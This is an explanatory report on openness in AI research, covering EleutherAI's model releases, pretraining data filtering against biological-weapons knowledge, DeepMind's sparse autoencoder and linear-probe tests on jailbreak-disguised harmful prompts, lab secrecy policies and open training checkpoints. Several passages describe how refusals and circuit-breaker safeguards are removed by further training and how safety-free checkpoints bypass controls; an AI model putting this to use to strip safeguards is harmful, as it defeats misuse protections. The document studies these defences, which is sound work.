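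EleutherAI also argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that making a model much bigger was enough to make it much better. EleutherAI said that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can".

This is right about rich companies and governments, several of which had already trained models of similar size or larger. EleutherAI's experience makes it doubtful for anyone else. Its volunteers depended on free hardware from Google and then from CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, and a global chip shortage delayed them for months. After founding the group, they took 19 months to release GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Most small groups could not have done this, so publishing the weights gave them a model they would otherwise have lacked.

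EleutherAI answered that small groups mattered little. It guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and that those actors could get the technology anyway. Black and colleagues similarly thought that companies and governments able to train large models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. This is plausible for propaganda, the main worry at the time, since a government can already pay people to write it. The argument is much less convincing for biological weapons, where a few people with the right help might do enormous damage.

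EleutherAI was also confident that models of GPT-3's size were not catastrophically dangerous, because GPT-3 existed and no catastrophe had followed. But OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own computers and could cut off users. The absence of a catastrophe under those conditions is only weak evidence about what happens when people can alter the model in private. EleutherAI accepted that some models should stay private, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3. It did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models.

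Some critics worried less about misuse than about speeding up AI development in general. Black and colleagues replied that the leading companies already had better models, so the release would mainly help researchers with less money. This argument is stronger for the weights than for EleutherAI's other releases. Black and colleagues note in a footnote that AI21 Labs trained its commercial model Jurassic-1 on the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection of text EleutherAI had published for its own models. AI21 could presumably have collected other data, but using the Pile saved it some of the work.

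Black and colleagues wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", so it is a poor precedent for publishing a frontier model. It also does little to address Leahy's worry in 2019, which was about developers' habits rather than the danger of one model.

It is unclear whether any review could have stopped the release. In January 2021, long before the model existed, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave would lend it hardware and that it would publish the resulting weights in return, which it had planned to do anyway. When the model was finished, people could use it through a hosted service for a week before the weights came out, but members spent that week writing documentation and running benchmarks. The tests in the paper covered language, mathematics and factual knowledge, not misuse. The GPT-Neo weights had stayed on members' hard drives for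 months before their release because the group regarded those models as practice and had more or less forgotten them.

### A smaller group with different work

By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth-largest public language model, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI decided that researchers no longer depended on it for access to large models, so it stopped trying to train the largest open one. In early 2023 it became a non-profit institute, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time. It said it made the change because most people could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job.

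In late 2026 EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It now works on interpretability (how models represent and process information), training data and evaluation. It built Pythia, a set of models for studying training, and the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. It also maintains a widely used program for testing language models. Anyone can still read discussions on the public Discord server, but EleutherAI now asks people who come to learn about AI research to mainly observe. Beginners can instead apply to a five-week mentored programme, described in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*.

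### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

EleutherAI's most important later contribution to the question of release is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study with AISI and the University of Oxford. Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, often within a few hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data to leave little dangerous knowledge to recover.

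Their filter searched for about 6,000 specialist terms and flagged any document containing at least two. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The version that worked best overall used only the word search for the main part of training, removing 8.42 per cent of documents, and both steps for the final part. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were identical apart from their training data, so the researchers could attribute differences between them to that data.

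To measure the result, they used a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, while guessing among the four options should score 25, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful topics.

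| What the testers did | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the questions directly | Scored near chance | Scored about as low |
| Trained it further on harmless Wikipedia text | Score did not rise | Safeguard soon failed |
| Trained it further on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology papers | Score rose, but stayed below that of the ordinary unfiltered model | Safeguard failed after a little training |
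| Gave it a passage containing the answer | Did almost as well as the ordinary model | Largely failed to use the passage |
| Trained it on the papers and gave it the passage | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |

Filtering had little effect on the models' other abilities. It withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training, more than ten times as many as the safeguards that developers add after training. But that attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could easily continue for longer. They expected good training data to be harder to get than computing time. Creating the biology dataset and related tests had cost other researchers more than $200,000. Filtering may therefore stop people who lack such data, but probably not a well-funded laboratory. This conclusion differs from EleutherAI's earlier view that trying to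 keep the technology from bad actors was futile.

The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, and the test measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to make a weapon. Filtering seems less useful against bad behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can produce without precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology texts to the training data. This did not improve on filtering, and they published that result too.

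Developers have to decide to filter the training data before training starts. If they consider publication only afterward, they would have to repeat much of the training to add this protection. Filtering also protects checkpoints from the middle of training, which don't yet have the safeguards that developers add at the end, so it is particularly suitable for groups that publish their models as they train them.

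O'Brien and colleagues published the models and the filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed, which would have made a convenient collection for an attacker. Withholding them was sensible but offers limited protection, because someone with the code could probably run it on similar public data and keep whatever it rejects. The original run took a day and a half on 80 processors. In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI invited outsiders to attack the models and look for cases where the models' protection was weaker than the group had found.

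Later research has mostly been encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly trained a model away from medical text while it was learning from everything else. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's predictions. Because they used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, their results also show how much useful knowledge a careless developer could suppress.

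*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company could offer the public a model trained on filtered data and offer trusted users a complete one. The company could add the missing material near the end of training instead of building two models from scratch. For open weights, this would work only if the complete version never leaked.

Censors can also use this technique. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that someone who filters a public dataset can influence other people's models without the developers knowing. This risk applies to EleutherAI because many others use the training data it publishes. It can reduce the risk by clearly labelling filtered datasets and publishing its filtering rules, even when it withholds the documents.

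## Unfinished research notes in AI safety, published or withheld

EleutherAI's members talked in public as they worked, so they seldom had to decide whether a half-finished result was ready to share. Most AI safety groups work in private and face that decision constantly. They build up small experiments, failed ideas and hunches that nobody will turn into a paper. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish some of this material as informal notes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Conjecture kept much of theirs private because they feared that ideas meant to make AI safer could also make it more powerful.

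### Notes that come with a warning

Anthropic's team was publishing unfinished research notes by May 2023. That month's *Circuits Updates* (2023) included early research that the team expected to write up properly and minor points it would probably never put in a paper. By September 2025 Anthropic was describing the notes as monthly. It asked readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting, and repeated the request in the June 2026 edition.

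Google DeepMind's team adopted the format in 2024. In its first progress update, the team also warned readers that it expected some of the contents to be wrong. Where it could, it stated its confidence in each result and the evidence behind it. Those statements help readers more than a general warning, which applies equally to a careful replication and a passing thought.

Both teams were studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each list using a few entries from a very large dictionary:

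x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a dictionary entry, and almost all the a's are zero. Researchers call the entries latents and hope each one matches a concept people can recognize.

Some latents stop responding to anything during training. In its January 2024 notes, Anthropic suggested adding a training term to revive them. Google DeepMind tried this within months and found that it worked less well than the existing method of resetting dead latents. DeepMind then improved the new method until it was competitive, but saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tested several suggestions from Anthropic's February notes and adopted only one. Anthropic therefore had its ideas tested by a rival laboratory before writing a paper about them, which is the kind of help Raymond promised to people who release early.

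### A promising method loses to a simple one

By 2025 many interpretability researchers had put much of their effort into SAEs without a good way to tell how well SAEs worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the latents. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried using SAEs for something practical. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with a hard problem like detecting deception, they should already beat simpler methods at something.

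They chose to detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model. They compared SAE-based detectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. The probe could use all the activations, while the SAE-based detectors used between one and 50 latents.

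The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. It disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, wordings designed to trick a model into complying. It also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with kinds of disguise that were not in the training data. The team expected SAEs to do better here, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

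The linear probe scored 0.999 on this test, where 1 would mean ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A detector using a single latent could not fit even the training prompts well. A detector using about 20 latents worked adequately on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on activations that an SAE had rebuilt from its latents. On the hardest test, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

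SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one latent separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but it was responding to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences from the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

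The team stopped prioritising research on improving SAEs. It planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, on models that researchers deliberately train to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour and said others should still study the limits of SAEs, but it suspected the field had invested too much in them.

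One experiment would be weak evidence for such a large change, and Smith and colleagues said that it would not have been enough alone. Other groups had found that SAEs gave disappointing results when used to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The peer-reviewed paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that detectors built on SAEs had no consistent advantage. That finding is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because two members of DeepMind's team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote the paper.

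That paper also shows how an early note can leave readers too optimistic. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier informal post by the same researchers. SAEs had repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a good rival method.

### What other researchers made of it

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had tested the wrong claim. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The experiment tested whether a detector improves when it relies on only a few concepts, and Marks had never seen a strong reason to expect that it would. He added that when a method that involves no interpretability wins, researchers should become less confident in interpretability as a whole, not only in SAEs.

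Nanda replied that many results together had changed his mind, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this one deserved. He still thought SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as spotting harmful intent. He would have accepted a small gap, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

Marks's best objection was to the choice of task. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and the team had thousands, but for some safety problems they may be very hard to get. A model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear can give the same answers, so it is hard to label which is which. Marks thought interpretability was most valuable in cases like these. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common in practice if developers put enough effort into collecting data. The experiment cannot settle this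 disagreement, because DeepMind chose a problem where labels were available.

The report also included a change to SAE training that the team had barely checked, and two leftover "TODO" reminders. One reader objected that the change seemed arbitrary, then realized that the authors had raised similar doubts in that part's conclusion. An author explained that they would have checked it more if they had been continuing with SAEs, but thought releasing it was better than not. The reader's oversight was harmless, but it shows why a warning should appear next to the result it applies to.

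Anthropic kept working on SAEs, and in its June 2026 notes it called them a valuable tool and presented a new variety. Smith and colleagues did not persuade everyone, but they gave other groups a test to try and a simple rival method to beat. They also reported that a linear probe, which takes little compute, could help developers monitor models for misuse. If they had stopped working on SAEs without saying why, other teams might have spent months finding out the same things.

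### MIRI keeps its results private

By contrast, Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its results inside the organization unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. He set out no formal levels of secrecy, but said MIRI could later choose an audience for each finding, such as the general public or other safety groups that also worked in private.

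MIRI was looking for clearer basic concepts for thinking about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Soares called this work "deconfusion". He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, whose hundreds of pages on electromagnetism James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. On this view, other scientists could wait for the equations, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take a lot of time and help them little.

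Soares used two other comparisons to explain the possible danger. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and he thought MIRI should share discoveries like that widely. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. A discovery of that kind might help people build more powerful AI years later, in ways nobody could predict when it was published. Since MIRI could not tell which kind it would find, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

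He also thought that the prospect of publication made researchers censor themselves. MIRI's staff avoided whole areas of thought when they had not yet worked out whether an idea was safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of impressions from people who already worried about the problem. MIRI did not compare what its staff produced with and without this confidentiality.

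Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and that outsiders who could have built on its ideas would not see them. Secrecy would also bring social and practical burdens. He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full. He also acknowledged that releasing a finding later would give others less time to use it and make them more likely to duplicate it.

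In its 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed. It has since turned mainly to policy work and public communication. Because the technical details were private, other researchers could learn much less from this failure than from DeepMind's. The policy was meant to limit the harm if the research succeeded, so the failure doesn't show that it was a mistake. But secrecy had drawbacks for MIRI whether or not it had anything dangerous to hide.

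### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture wrote its rules down in much more detail. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covered information, such as a new way to train networks faster, that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). Staff also had to hide that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a published technique for faster training, because disclosing this could draw attention to the technique.

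| Level | Who could know | How people could make it more widely available |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator had to agree to make it private |
| Private | Particular groups, such as another safety organization | Everyone on the project had to agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve publication |
| Public | Anyone | Conjecture assumed that it could never take the information back |

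Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Anyone who leaked information intentionally would lose their job. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, or another senior manager would if Leahy was the suspect.

Conjecture justified these divisions with arithmetic in a post explaining its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. If each person keeps a secret with probability p, the chance that n people all keep it is pⁿ. With 30 people who are each 99 per cent reliable, the chance is 74 per cent. If each is 95 per cent reliable, it falls to 21 per cent. Like the unilateralist's curse, this calculation assumes that people fail independently, but the conclusion that fewer people should know each secret is sound even if they don't.

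Conjecture said that making non-disclosure the default forced it to consider the long-term effects of each piece of work before publication, while it could still prevent damage. This was a deliberate change from EleutherAI, where Leahy had relied on members' judgement.

One reader of the policy thought it would be too slow, because unanimous agreement is hard to get and waiting for outside reviewers could turn days into months. The reader suggested that reviewers commit to answering within a month. The same reader worried that Leahy, as the only person who knew all the secrets, would have nobody to discuss strategy with, and proposed giving a second person full access. This second person could also have noticed if Leahy misjudged a project. Another reader pointed out that a secret became harder to release as more people learned it, because each of them gained a veto. The policy also left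 Leahy and the project leaders to make the hardest judgement, whether an idea was dangerous, with little guidance beyond five examples.

In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture reported that its strict policy on hazardous ideas was binding on all staff. Other organizations had praised the policy, but none had publicly adopted anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Conjecture also concluded that it had spent too long polishing its harmless research, and promised to publish that work sooner and in rougher form, even if some of it turned out to be "stupid".

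This combination is sensible, but it works only if outsiders can still judge the organization's main work. Conjecture withheld technical details under the policy when it moved to cognitive emulation, a new research plan to build AI that reasons in humanlike ways. Outside researchers then found it hard to tell whether the plan was promising.

### Does publishing early help safety more than it helps capabilities?

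People who favour publishing argue that alignment is too hard for a few small groups to solve in private. They say newcomers can't build on documents they never see, and researchers find more mistakes when strangers read their work. Conjecture accepted much of this, writing that 99 per cent of ideas are "brain food", valuable only when shared.

People who favour withholding reply that anyone who understands a system better can usually improve it. Most people who might read a safety paper work on making AI more capable, or have careers that reward it. One piece of evidence for this worry is that Anthropic's published research on induction heads, mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, was a core motivation for two later papers on making models more capable. A few ideas may also cause most of the harm, so a long record of harmless publications is weak evidence that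 the next one will be harmless.

The gains from two papers are small compared with what companies have gained from larger models and more computing power. But the example shows that researchers can't assume interpretability is harmless, especially if it improves. Tools that explained models well enough to reveal deception would probably also help developers find and fix whatever limits a model's performance.

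The disagreement is partly about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Soares noted that if existing methods were already close to producing it, MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect capabilities. Withholding them for long would then prevent less harm, and would use up the time other safety researchers had to benefit from them. Someone who expects several decades of further research has more reason to worry that a published idea might eventually advance capabilities.

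The decision is fairly easy for some kinds of research. A negative result like DeepMind's gives little help to anyone building a stronger model and can save safety researchers months of work, so a team should normally publish it quickly. A method for training models faster mainly helps capabilities, so a safety group that finds one has good reason to keep it private. The decision is harder for new theories about how models work. A team that withholds a theory has no obvious point at which to release it, whereas a software flaw, like those Claude Mythos Preview found, can be kept secret until someone has fixed it.

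### More papers than people can read

Even harmless notes take up readers' time. A specialist who knows the team at DeepMind can judge how much to trust a five-paragraph experiment, but someone new to the field will find this harder. AI has also made it easy for anyone to produce work that looks finished.

arXiv, the website where computer scientists usually post papers before peer review, has started to restrict what it accepts. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section now takes review articles, which summarize a field, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reported that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them written with AI, which its volunteer moderators struggled to handle. The restriction leaves ordinary research papers alone. It does delay people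 with a timely argument about AI policy, who may now wait months for a journal or turn to a blog.

arXiv has also become stricter about careless use of AI. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output. Moderators need incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This catches the most careless authors. A polished paper with a subtle error would pass.

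For its 2026 edition, STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, ran an *Experimental Program* that offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini model, so that they could correct technical mistakes before submitting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

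In November 2026 the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. That is roughly double if 800 is the figure for each edition, and roughly four times the average if it is the total for both. The limit of five papers per person does little to hold down the total, because 333 people working alone could submit 1,665 papers without breaking it. Nobody knows how many more papers people would have submitted without the new rules.

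Putting names on submissions may do more good than the limit, because authors risk their reputations if they submit something they don't understand. Anthropic and DeepMind take a similar risk with their informal notes, so readers have a reason to take the notes seriously. An unknown researcher has less reputation to lose, so when one warns that their work is unfinished, readers have less basis for judging whether it is worth their time.

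## BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo, which published training logs and intermediate checkpoints

The BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo teams published training logs and intermediate checkpoints, along with code and much of their data. With the logs and checkpoints, other people can run their own experiments on how a model learned, instead of only reading about results in a research note. Most of this material came out after training had finished, so these are mainly examples of complete release and only partly of early release.

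Besides the weights, a checkpoint can contain the optimizer state, a record of recent adjustments to the weights that the training software uses to decide how large the next ones should be. Developers need it to resume the run properly from that point. A training log records the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, every few steps, and usually the speed and settings of the run. The best logs also include notes explaining why the developers changed a setting or went back to an earlier checkpoint.

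Someone who has only the final weights cannot tell whether an ability appeared gradually or suddenly. They also cannot resume training from a midpoint with different data.

| Project | Public while training was under way | Published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Charts of the loss, the engineers' diary, progress posts | Weights, intermediate checkpoints, part of the training data |
| Pythia (2023) | An early version of the models, which EleutherAI then retrained | 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, the code, the exact order of the data |
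| OLMo (since 2024) | Little, apart from training software for the next model | Weights, checkpoints, data, code, logs, test results |

### BLOOM's engineers kept a public diary

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and generates text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience trained it on a French public supercomputer from 11 March to 6 July 2022 and published the weights about a week later. In its announcement, BigScience counted more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries. That figure includes people who worked on data, ethics, evaluation and other parts of the project over a year, while a much smaller engineering team ran the training.

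Anyone could follow BLOOM's training loss on live charts or read the engineers' diary, which also covered an unsuccessful pilot with a 104-billion-parameter model. The pilot's training repeatedly became unstable and failed to recover, probably because of the number format the older processors used. BigScience switched to newer processors and a different format for BLOOM. A team planning a similar run could learn more from that failure than from the finished model, which reflects only the settings that worked.

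BLOOM's training run was fairly uneventful. According to the project's paper, one or two processors failed each week, but the engineers had spares and saved a checkpoint every three hours, so they lost little work. A software bug and a lack of disk space caused longer stoppages of five to ten hours. The loss jumped once and quickly came down.

The BLOOM project released its training record early, but not the model. Outsiders could watch the run and comment on it, but they had to wait for the final weights to test what the model could do.

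BigScience published BLOOM's weights under a licence with 13 restrictions on use. For example, it bans using the model to give medical advice, and generating text without saying that a machine wrote it. People who pass on BLOOM or a modified version must pass on the restrictions too. The licence gives companies a legal reason to comply, but it does not stop an anonymous user with a copy of the weights. Because of the restrictions, BLOOM is not open source in the usual sense, which allows use for any purpose.

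### Pythia, a set of models made for comparison

EleutherAI's Pythia suite has models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version with duplicate documents removed. It published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, 2,464 in all. Each set includes the untrained model, ten checkpoints from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest, and one from every thousandth step after that.

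All the models trained on the same version of the data were given it in the same order, so if a large model can do something at step 50,000 that a small one can't, the difference can't be due to their training text. Researchers can also work out exactly which passages a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint and which were still to come.

In the *Pythia* paper (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues used this to test whether models are more likely to memorize passages they read late in training. They found that a passage's position made little difference, so placing sensitive text early would do little to protect it. In another experiment they went back to a checkpoint, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7 per cent of the training data, and ran that part again. The resulting models showed less gender bias on standard tests. Without the checkpoint, they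 would have had to repeat the whole run.

EleutherAI had already released an early version of the Pythia suite when it found that the batch size (the amount of text a model processes per step) differed between models. It retrained the suite, added the very early checkpoints, and kept the old models available. The two versions performed equally well on benchmarks, but readers of a Pythia study now have to check which one the researchers used.

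### What the OLMo record includes

Ai2 released the first OLMo models (now spelled Olmo) in February 2024, with more than 500 checkpoints per model, saved every 1,000 steps. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a much longer process, which Ai2 calls the "model flow". It covers general training on 5.9 trillion tokens, then harder material such as mathematics and code, then very long documents, and finally separate branches for chat and for step-by-step reasoning. Ai2 published the data for every stage and a checkpoint from each major milestone, so outsiders can start a new branch from any of them. It also offers a tool that searches the training data for text that matches the model's output.

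Ai2 published Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in November 2025 and presented it as finished. It then resumed the same training run for another 21 days on 224 processors and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1. The November model was therefore close to an early release, since it was a checkpoint from a run that Ai2 had not exhausted.

Google has since tested whether the Olmo 3 record is complete enough for others to repeat the training. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe training the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with different software on a different kind of chip. They matched Ai2's results through the first two stages, including on text held back from training. Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 had failed because OpenAI's paper left out details of the kind that Ai2 made public. Google was also advertising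 its chips, and Ai2's team co-wrote the post, so both groups had reason to want the test to succeed. The result still shows that a well-equipped group can repeat the work.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026), by Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, uses a stricter definition of openness. It calls a model "fully open and sovereign" only if an outsider could derive its weights from public sources, using public instructions for every step. But it accepts widely used collections of web text as a starting point and does not require everything that went into making them.

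Failures and false starts are the hardest part of the record to publish. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82 per cent of a training effort goes into exploration rather than the final model. Publishing only the final run's checkpoints leaves out all of that exploration. For Olmicro, a set of five small models released on 30 November 2026, Ai2 also published logs and the shorter experiments it had used to compare designs.

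Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the Olmicro models as successors to Pythia, whose largest model does no better than chance on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. The Olmicro models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and come with 1,707 checkpoints, most of them saved 1,000 training steps apart. The smallest model takes about a day to train on one eight-processor machine, so a university group could repeat the whole run.

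### Two things researchers learned from checkpoints

Developers would like to know, before an expensive training run ends, which passages the model will reproduce word for word, since some may contain private information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues used Pythia to test whether they could predict this. They gave a model 32 tokens from its training data and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

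The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 95.6 per cent of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model had memorized. But these made up only 19.7 per cent of everything the larger model had memorized, so a developer who used the small model to predict what the larger one would memorize would miss about four passages in five. Partly trained checkpoints were also unreliable predictors unless they came from a run that had already used a sizeable share of its computing, so a developer would have to spend much of the money that an early warning was meant to save.

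The second study, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), examined when models learn to correct themselves. Most researchers had looked for this ability in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards right answers. Its researchers, at the company Essential AI, gave partly trained OLMo 2 models chains of reasoning that contained deliberate mistakes and had the models continue them. A model that didn't correct the mistakes would usually give a wrong answer. The ability appeared early in general training and improved steadily. After 4 trillion tokens, and before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model corrected mistakes on all six of the researchers' tests.

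This is convincing about the timing, but checkpoints alone can't show the cause. The web contains many examples of people noticing their own mistakes, which might be enough to explain it, but investigating this also requires the training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that traced a model's social reasoning to its training data and found that writing with a lot of dialogue had an outsized influence.

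Open records also help outsiders find errors that make a model look better than it is. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can exaggerate a model's progress. Ai2 had tools for removing test questions from its data. A developer that kept its data private would have avoided the embarrassment, and its users would have continued to trust the scores.

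### What it costs to publish everything

Storage is the easiest cost to calculate:

storage = parameters × bytes per parameter × number of checkpoints.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of 154 checkpoints of the largest Pythia model take up 12 billion × 2 × 154 bytes, or about 3.7 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. The weights of 154 BLOOM checkpoints would take up about 54 terabytes. A BLOOM checkpoint that includes the optimizer state is 2.3 terabytes, so 154 of those would take up about 354 terabytes. BigScience saved a full checkpoint every three hours for 117 days, and keeping them all would have required more than 2,000 terabytes.

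Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, was roughly tripling the storage for everything Ai2 publishes, to nearly two petabytes (2,000 terabytes). Hugging Face also lifted its usual limits on download speed, because a model with hundreds of checkpoints is of little use if it takes weeks to download. Few university groups could get such an arrangement. Publishing only the weights for most checkpoints, and including the optimizer state for a few, takes less storage but makes it harder to resume training from the checkpoints without it.

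Documentation and support take staff time. Someone has to label each checkpoint, record which data it had seen, keep old code working and answer questions from outside users, often for years after the model is no longer competitive. A small correction adds to this work, as EleutherAI's two versions of Pythia show.

Developers that disclose their training data are also easier to sue than those that say nothing about their sources. The Pile, Pythia's training data, included Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July 2023 Sarah Silverman and two novelists sued Meta, relying partly on a paper in which Meta had named Books3 among the sources for its first Llama model. A judge ruled for Meta on the main claim in 2025. Ai2 says it does not collect text from behind paywalls or from sites that forbid automated collection. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a site can permit collection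 of work whose copyright belongs to someone else.

Intermediate checkpoints usually lack safety training. This adds little risk if the final weights will be public anyway, since people can remove the safety training from those. The risk is greater when the final model will be available only through a controlled service, because a late checkpoint would let people bypass it. A company that restricts its final model should therefore restrict its late checkpoints too. Pythia and OLMo are too small for this to matter much, but it would matter a great deal for a model that can find new software flaws.

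### Ai2 kept training models from scratch in 2026

In March 2026 it looked as if OLMo might not have a successor. GeekWire reported that Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving, partly because he wanted to work on the largest models. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", but said work on OLMo would continue. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, left for Microsoft. The Decoder linked the departures to Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers applied AI to building costly general models. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a researcher who worked on OLMo explained his own departure and described the models as influential despite being far from the frontier.

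Ai2 kept developing models, however. In May it started up a new computing cluster, part of a five-year project that the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia had funded with $152 million. On 9 October Ai2 wrote that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training", the first and longest stage of building a model from scratch. The Olmicro models, which Ai2 had also trained from scratch, followed in November.

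Ai2 published some of the tools for the next Olmo before the model itself. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software, released on 1 October, as one of the core systems behind that model. Outsiders can find bugs in the software while the training run is still going on, which is closer to Raymond's idea of releasing early than anything Ai2 did for Olmo 3. What follows this model is less certain, because the foundation now funds individual proposals instead of giving money every year, and OLMo may have to compete with projects on health or climate.

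### Openness often shrinks from one model to the next

OLMo has stayed open through several versions, which is not typical. In *What Carries Forward?* (2026), Islam and Zaman examined what developers had disclosed about training 41 models from 17 families. They scored each model on 24 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer had said how it acquired its data or how much computing power it used. They also compared each model with the next in its family.

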